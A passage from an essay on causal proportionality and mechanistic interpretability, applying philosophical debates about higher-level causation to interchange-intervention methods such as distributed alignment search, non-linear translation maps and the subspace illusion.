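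Blanchard gives a different reply, about explanations of single events. Shades are mutually exclusive, since a target can't be scarlet and cyan at once, but a target can be red while someone tickles the pigeon. If we say that the pigeon pecked because the target was red, we imply that changing the target to green, and doing nothing else, would have prevented the peck. If we say that it pecked because the target was red or someone tickled it or someone fed it, we no longer imply this, because we leave open that the pigeon may have been reacting to tickling. We also wrongly suggest that stopping the tickling might have mattered.

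Replacing "scarlet" with "red" doesn't have this disadvantage. Any change from scarlet to cyan is also a change from red to not-red, so the broader claim includes the information in the narrower one and adds to it.

The distinction is sometimes hard to apply. Blanchard considers the worry that "a red stimulus" might itself lump together a red tile and a red shirt, whose colors can vary independently, but takes the phrase to refer to the particular object the pigeon saw. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* still raises the concern that the criterion would count many ordinary causes as lumped.

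Different activations of a single site are alternatives in Blanchard's sense. The first pair's site can't hold both (1, 0) and (0, 1) at once, so merging them into "different" is like merging scarlet and maroon into "red".

The lumping problem arises when we choose a larger site. Suppose we treat the units for both pairs in the equality network as one site, with inputs of 0 and 1. The coarsest division then has two classes, one where the pairs stand in the same relation and one where they don't. This two-class variable passes every swap, but we can't use it to predict what would happen if we changed only the first pair. For that, we need a model with a separate variable for each pair. Both models are correct, and we can't use the swap test to choose between them. The researcher has to decide which parts of the network to treat separately before looking for the coarsest division.

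Another proposal, which the survey attributes to Yablo and Jäger, is to weigh proportionality against how natural or unified the cause is. To illustrate a difficulty with this proposal, the survey describes a pigeon trained to peck at both red things and yellow things. "Red or yellow" seems like two causes lumped together. Suppose all and only red or yellow objects turn out to reflect a particular kind of photon. They would then have something natural in common, but "red or yellow" would still seem like two causes, because the pigeon's eyes don't respond to those photons. In a swap test that measures only pecking, "red or yellow" would be the coarsest variable that passes. Whether researchers may define such gerrymandered classes freely is a separate problem.

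### Did the activation cause the output?

For the input (1, 0, 1, 0), the equality network classifies the two pairs as standing in the same relation, and replacing the activation (1, 0) with (0, 1) doesn't change this output. If the causal relation were realization-insensitive, List and Menzies would conclude that the first pair's being "different" caused the output and the activation (1, 0) did not.

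But even on their account, passing the test isn't enough to show that the high-level variable has the right grain. With inputs of 0 and 1, this network passes every swap. However, if a situation counts as closer when fewer inputs are changed, the relation is realization-sensitive, and the activation is a cause as well.

The philosopher Neil McDonnell has argued that the account itself is implausible because it makes many ordinary causal claims false. We say that drinking hemlock killed Socrates, though another poison would also have killed him, and that a dog's bark woke a baby, though any loud noise would have done so. List and Menzies could reply that these alternatives weren't close possibilities. McDonnell answers that the pigeon example doesn't specify whether other shades of red were close possibilities either, yet List and Menzies assume they were.

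McDonnell's other main example is standard in the literature on causation. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window. If she hadn't, Billy would have thrown it and broken the window. Nearly everyone agrees that Suzy's throw caused the window to break. On List and Menzies' account it didn't, because the window would have broken anyway. On their account, the cause was that a child threw a rock.

Lewis handled such cases with a chain of causes. Suzy's throw caused the rock to pass through a certain point in the air, and its passing through that point caused the window to break. List and Menzies could accept both steps, but the throw still wouldn't be proportional to the breaking, so they would have to accept that a cause of a cause is not always a cause. McDonnell concludes that proportionality makes explanations better but isn't a condition for causal claims to be true.

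Kertész (2019), in *The chances of higher-level causation*, objects to a different step, arguing that the case for downward exclusion tacitly treats realizers like shades of a color, a comparison Menzies explicitly rejects. This objection seems less serious for networks, because an alignment map makes (1, 0) a case of "different" by definition, much as anything crimson is red by definition. Kertész also argues that a cause with several realizers and one of those realizers can sometimes both be proportional to the same effect, so exclusion should be less common than List and Menzies think.

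Woodward rejects the inference to exclusion altogether, because his minimal condition, (M*), requires only that some intervention on the cause would change the effect. In *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy*, Marras and Yli-Vakkuri use a version of this condition to argue that higher-level causes are always accompanied by lower-level ones. An intervention that stops the effect by removing a higher-level property must also remove whatever realizes that property, so the realizer meets the condition and is a cause too. They think List and Menzies' condition is more plausible as a requirement for good explanations.

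Different-value swaps are interventions of this kind. Replacing (1, 0) with (0, 0) in the run on (1, 0, 1, 0) changes the network's answer, which shows that the first pair's being "different" is a cause of the answer under (M*). But the experimenter changed the high-level value by changing the activation, so the same swap also shows that the activation is a cause. The test gives no reason to accept one conclusion and reject the other.

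The formal theory also treats activations as causes. Constructive abstraction requires the high-level model to match the effects of interventions on the network, and if activations had no effects, there would be nothing to match. To conclude that the high-level value excludes the activation as a cause, we would have to add List and Menzies' requirement that causes be proportional, together with a judgment about which alternatives are closest. The test therefore supports Woodward's view that both are causes, and that when constancy holds, we can explain the output without saying which activation was present.

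## Can the classes be drawn so that almost any network passes?

Yablo used "red" in his claim about the pigeon, and List and Menzies grouped firing patterns into an intention. Both started from properties we already had words for, rather than constructing classes to fit their claims or definitions. Researchers studying a network also choose the high-level variable beforehand and calculate its value from the input. But they often use a search such as distributed alignment search (DAS) to choose which part of the activation to swap, and the search is optimized to make the swaps succeed. If the search has enough freedom, the swaps will succeed whether or not the network uses the variable.

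### Describing a network in new coordinates

A translation is a one-to-one function that re-describes a network's states in terms of new variables, so we can always convert back without losing information. The rotation in DAS is one example. As in DAS, we intervene by replacing the value of a new variable and then translating the result back.

In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues give an example that depends surprisingly heavily on a translation. A circuit for the equality task has two intermediate variables, D1 and D2. D1 is 1 if the first two inputs are the same, and 0 otherwise. D2 is the answer to the whole task, which is 1 if the two pairs stand in the same relation. The circuit computes D2 directly from all four inputs and copies it to the output, so D1 has no effect on anything.

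The usual high-level model has one variable for each pair, B1 and B2. We can get both from the circuit by letting B1 be D1 and letting B2 be 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise. This is a translation, since we can recover D1 and D2 from B1 and B2. The table shows a swap with the base (1, 0, 1, 0), where both pairs are unequal, and the source (0, 0, 1, 0), where the first pair is equal. The high-level model predicts the answer "different relations".

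| | D1 | D2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no swap | 0 | 1 | Same relation |
| Swap D1 | 1 | 1 | Same relation |
| Swap B1 and translate back | 1 | 0 | Different relations |

Swapping D1 has no effect, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 50%, like that of any inert site on this task. Swapping B1 always gives the predicted answer, so its IIA is 100%. This works because translating back rewrites D2. The translation compares the new first pair with the old second pair, and the circuit only copies the result.

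A high-level model is an abstraction under translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of that network. The definition depends on which translations are permitted, such as all linear ones or all possible ones. Geiger and colleagues propose it as an account of what it takes for a system to implement a computation. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not determine where in the low-level model each high-level variable is represented.

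### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the translation, almost any network passes. Take any algorithm that solves a task and any network that solves it too. Then the algorithm is an abstraction under translation of the network, as long as the interventions use only values that inputs, or other such interventions, can produce. The theorem has five assumptions:

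- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activation.
- From every layer, each possible answer is the clear winner for at least one activation.
- The network is large enough to give each high-level variable a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
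- The network answers every input correctly.

Most of these conditions are plausible for large models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights satisfies the second condition with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The hand-built equality network doesn't satisfy it, because the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same activation.

We can follow the proof with the adding network, the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6).

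1. Give each activation that occurs in an ordinary run new coordinates, chosen so that no two activations have the same value on any coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the activation, and therefore the input. There are enough real numbers to do this because the inputs are countable.
2. Swap the coordinate assigned to the first sum. The new combination has one coordinate that identifies the source and a spare one that still identifies the base. Together they determine what the high-level model predicts, which is 12.
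3. Find an activation that makes the network output 12, and define the translation so that the combination converts back into that activation. Tiny changes to the activation don't affect the answer, so there are infinitely many to choose from, and every combination can have its own.
4. Do the same for all other combinations, extend the translation to the rest of the space, and go on to the next layer.

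The translation is in effect a lookup table of the high-level model's predicted answers. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, because building the table requires perfect information about the network and its activations.

Constancy holds under this translation, even for classes with more than one member. For example, the sources (4, 5, 6) and (9, 0, 1) supply different realizers of 9, and both lead to the output 12 in the base (1, 2, 3). But this is because we matched each combination with an activation that outputs 12. The result would be the same even if the original network had responded quite differently to the two activations.

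### How hard are the maps to find?

A proof that a translation exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn three kinds of translation. The identity map leaves the units as they are, and the linear map is essentially the rotation used in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, which can bend the activation space as well as rotate it.

The network for the equality task had three hidden layers of 16 units. With linear maps, IIA for the variables that encode whether each pair is equal fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that those variables are present early and then disappear. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached more than 80% IIA even in a network with random weights.

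A third algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The theorem suggests that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues looked into why they hadn't found it. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, the non-linear map reached over 99% on those same swaps, but with the usual 1.28 million it didn't exceed 55% even on its training data. The network had retained the objects' identities, since no two of 1.28 million inputs gave the same activation. But inputs that agreed on both relations could produce extremely close activations, and the map probably lacked the capacity to separate them.

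Geiger and colleagues later wrote that Sutter's team found the required interventions strikingly difficult to identify and that multilayered reversible networks couldn't learn them. This is true only of the first-object algorithm. For the smallest language models, Sutter and colleagues did have to use higher numerical precision and a different learning rate, and in one run the error hardly changed for thousands of steps before dropping suddenly.

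The most telling experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to decide whether at least one of two conditions holds: the first and second pairs of objects both match, or the second and third pairs both match. One algorithm evaluates each condition and then checks whether either is true. Another checks whether the second pair matches and whether the first or third does, and then whether both results are true. Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to make one network follow the first algorithm and another follow the second. The table gives approximate IIA at the layer they trained.

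| Algorithm the network learned | Map | IIA for the two conjunctions | IIA for the second pair and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conjunctions | Linear | 100% | 75% |
| Two conjunctions | Non-linear | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Second pair and the rest | Linear | 65% | 100% |
| Second pair and the rest | Non-linear | 100% | 100% |

The linear maps identified the right algorithm in each network, while the non-linear maps fitted both algorithms equally well. The researchers tested the maps on swaps they hadn't used for training, so the non-linear maps had not merely memorized examples.

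### Language models that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues also studied Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They used the same task that Asiaee gave GPT-2, which is to finish a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The high-level variable was whether the two names appear in the same order or in reverse order the second time.

Non-linear maps gave nearly perfect IIA in untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly from the beginning. Linear maps scored nearly perfectly only once the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in line with its accuracy. For one of five versions of this model, the researchers found no good map, although that version had learned the task.

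The theorem requires the network to solve the task, so it does not cover the untrained models. Their perfect scores are also incompatible with full constancy. When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the model gives its ordinary answer. If that answer is wrong but every other source with the same high-level value leads to the right one, then the base's own activation has a different effect from the rest of its class.

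IIA doesn't reveal this because it compares the output with the high-level model's prediction. An experimenter can detect it by comparing the output after a same-value swap with the network's ordinary output for that base input. If swaps that should change nothing keep correcting the network's mistakes, the map has learned the task itself. Sutter and colleagues suspect that linear maps sometimes do this too, because IIA with these maps is occasionally higher than the network's accuracy. But this check can't reveal a problem when the network already gets every answer right, as in the theorem.

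Another experiment used one set of names for learning the map and a different set for testing it. For the untrained 410-million-parameter model, the non-linear map no longer worked. For the trained model it remained perfect, and the linear map still did reasonably well. (The main text of the paper reports the failure without this qualification, but the appendix shows that it affected only the untrained model.)

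### Control without explanation

Philosophers have faced a similar problem. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, then practically everything implements every computation. David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also preserve causal structure, with separate physical parts for the separate parts of the computation. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as a stronger version of the old argument because it seems to apply even to accounts with causal requirements.

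They still accept that the network implements the algorithm. On an interventionist view such as Woodward's, a successful translation has no obvious fault, because for every intervention on the high-level model it supplies an operation on the network that produces the predicted result. The operations are also modular, so we can change one high-level variable without changing the others. The idea of control doesn't exclude complicated operations.

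But an implementation may explain very little. Geiger and colleagues say we would rarely be satisfied with an account of one fixed set of inputs and outputs. We have usually seen only a small sample of what a system does, we may want to know how it will behave after further training, and the task tends to be open-ended. A child who can compare shapes and faces might be using the general algorithm for the equality task. If so, the child should also be able to compare arrows that point up or down, because the same steps apply once the child can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails, the internal state we took to mean "same" covers only some kinds of sameness.

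An algorithm can support such predictions only if the network itself sorts new inputs into the right classes. A lookup table made for old inputs gives us no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would respond to altered versions of a task, such as one with a price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

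The experiment with new names supports this reply, since the map for the untrained model failed when the names changed. But generalizing to new inputs doesn't always show that a map is right. The non-linear maps in the experiment with known algorithms worked on new random inputs and still fitted the wrong algorithm. The circuit with D1 and D2 is an even clearer case, because its translation is correct for all 16 possible inputs, so there are no new ones to test. The translation might fail if the task changed or the circuit learned something new.

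### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious remedy is to permit only linear maps. A rotation has far less freedom than a lookup table, and in Sutter and colleagues' experiments linear maps distinguished networks that non-linear maps did not. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps for this reason, and also because they can then compare the size of each change with the changes that ordinary swaps produce. Another argument for linear maps is that later layers can easily use information in linear form, because they begin by multiplying activations by weights.

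This restriction can exclude a genuine variable. Csordás and others trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that the networks stored symbols at different magnitudes along the same directions, so no rotation can separate them. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, but this may be partly because most researchers look only for linear representations. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear results are more informative, but admit that they can't justify it formally. Without the restriction, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, which is the dilemma their title refers to.

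A linear map can also be too permissive. The original DAS experiments showed that a rotation can raise the IIA of a random network if the layer is large enough. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps connect causally unrelated features so that they imitate the proposed variable. In one test, a map that combined a rotation with a further linear step made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone were less prone to this, but using only rotations missed meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map.

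### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, describes an illusion that can arise even when we swap an activation along only a single direction. The direction combines a part of the network that varies with the input but affects nothing and another part that could affect the output but normally doesn't vary. The swap uses the variation in the first part to activate the second.

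A three-unit network is enough to show how. The input x is 1 or −1. Unit a equals x but has no effect on the output. Unit d is always 0, and unit r equals x. The output is 2d + r, which equals x because d contributes nothing. Suppose a search returns the direction halfway between a and d as the candidate for the variable x. A swap along this direction replaces a + d with its value from the source input and leaves a − d unchanged.

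| | a | d | r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Source, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap both a and d | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Swap only along the direction | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The swap along the direction produces the source's output, as predicted, and the reverse swap also works, so IIA is 100%. But swapping both units completely has no effect. The partial swap sets d to 1, a value it never has in an ordinary run.

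The illusion mainly affects the difference condition. The site made up of a and d is inert, so no change of class there alters the output when the network runs normally, but the partial swap makes it look as if one does. Constancy does hold at the site, but only trivially, as it does at any inert site. A perfect score on same-value swaps therefore doesn't rule out the illusion.

The illusion can also make constancy seem to fail. Suppose a equals x for some inputs and 3x for others, depending on some irrelevant feature. Take a base with a = −3 and a source with a = −1, so that x is −1 in both. The partial swap changes a + d from −3 to −1 and keeps a − d at −3, which gives a = −2 and d = 1. The output changes from −1 to 1, even though the network normally gives the same output for a = −3 and a = −1. A search that rewards correct predictions will tend to avoid directions where this happens,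 so the illusions it finds will probably be false only about the difference between classes.

Makelov and colleagues found an illusion of this kind in a language model doing the task with two names. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), swapping along the illusory direction in one layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while swapping that layer's whole activation increased it by 8%. A larger effect from a direction than from the whole activation is therefore a useful warning, but it isn't conclusive, because the direction Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than the whole activation at its site.

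The size of the change is no guide either. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a swap along one direction never moves the activation farther than the full swap does. In the three-unit example, the full swap moves the activation a distance of 2, and the partial swap moves it 1.41. Grant and colleagues would classify the change in unit a as harmless, because it doesn't affect the output, but not the change in unit d.

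### Is the illusion really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the technical definition of an "illusion" is too broad. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, so a method that rejects every "illusion" would also reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues consider sound. They also argue that the cases found in practice are artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but they credit the examples with moving the field forward.

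If they are right about the definition, we can't rule out a direction just because part of it has no effect or is normally inactive. But this doesn't justify the result in the three-unit example, where we know from the weights that the output ordinarily depends on r and not on a or d. Whether such cases are common is an empirical question. Liu and Chen's tests, described earlier, suggest that DAS readily uses an inactive pathway if someone plants one, but rarely relied on out-of-range units in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models.

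To make the illusion less likely, Makelov and colleagues recommend swapping at bottlenecks, especially the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its results. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also chooses its subspaces without looking at the effects of swaps. It divides the activation into parts that are as independent as possible, so that a part from one run can combine with the rest of another without creating an unusual state. The illusory direction would fail this requirement. In the three-unit example, a + d and a − d are completely dependent, because they are always equal in ordinary runs, and the swap succeeds only by making them differ.

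### Natural variables and independent meanings

Another option is to require that the high-level variables correspond to natural parts or properties of the network. This would exclude the lookup table, and probably also the translation that turns D1 and D2 into B1 and B2. But this requirement needs a standard of naturalness, and Geiger and colleagues point out that an interventionist account of explanation doesn't supply one, because it covers only what we can manipulate and what would follow. The simplest standard, that a variable must correspond to particular units, would exclude too much, including the two relations in the trained equality network, which researchers found only after rotating the activations.

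We might instead ask what the network represents, and accept only algorithms whose variables match its representations. Geiger and colleagues use three criteria from Harding. An internal state represents a property if it carries information about that property, the system uses this information to do the task, and the state can be wrong. D1 carries information about the first pair, but the circuit doesn't use it, so D1 doesn't represent the pair's relation.

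But on many accounts, a state gets its meaning from its causal role, which is what the translation is supposed to identify. Geiger and colleagues accordingly find a sense in which the circuit does represent the relation, through the operation of changing D1 and D2 together rather than through a particular state. An account of representation can limit the choice of translation only if it relies on something other than causal role, such as how the system learned the task or how it handles new cases.

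The third criterion causes a different problem. Suppose a network treats one pair of unequal objects as equal and so gives a wrong answer. A high-level model with this exception built in would match the network perfectly, and under that model the network makes no error. We can say that the network misrepresents the pair only if we prefer the simpler model without the exception, even though it fits less well. A search that maximizes IIA would select the model with the exception.

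### What would make a pass informative?

With unlimited translations, the claim that a high-level variable is realization-insensitive somewhere in the network has almost no content. The theorem guarantees it for the variables of every algorithm that solves the task, so a pass can't be evidence for one algorithm over another. The claim that the variable is realization-insensitive at a particular site, in particular coordinates, does have content, because whether two activations there have the same effect in a given base depends on the network's weights. It loses that content when we choose the site and coordinates by looking at the same effects we then report.

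One way to avoid this is to fix the classes before testing any swaps. This is possible in the hand-built equality network, where the site is two specified units and we know from the weights why (1, 0) and (0, 1) are interchangeable. A researcher who has to search for the subspace can choose it by a criterion that ignores the effects of swaps, such as independence, or learn it on one task and test it unchanged on another. If same-value swaps then don't change the answer, it isn't because the researcher chose the subspace to get that result.

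The other way is to hold out some of the realizers. For a test of constancy, the researcher should hold out whole groups of inputs that differ in some respect the variable is supposed to ignore, such as names, objects or phrasing. The new realizers should then have the same effect in each base as the old ones. Holding out pairs of inputs, as Chang and colleagues did, isn't enough. Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear maps on new pairs, and untrained models still passed. Those models failed when the names were new, because the map had not been fitted to realizers of that kind.

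Neither precaution exposes every trick, so it also helps to run the search where there is nothing to find, either on an untrained network or with an arbitrary variable in place of the proposed one. Researchers have long done this with probes. If a linear map scores 95% on the trained network and 55% on the untrained one, most of the score reflects what the network has learned. But a non-linear map that scores 100% on both gives no evidence that the variable's realizers are interchangeable in the trained network.
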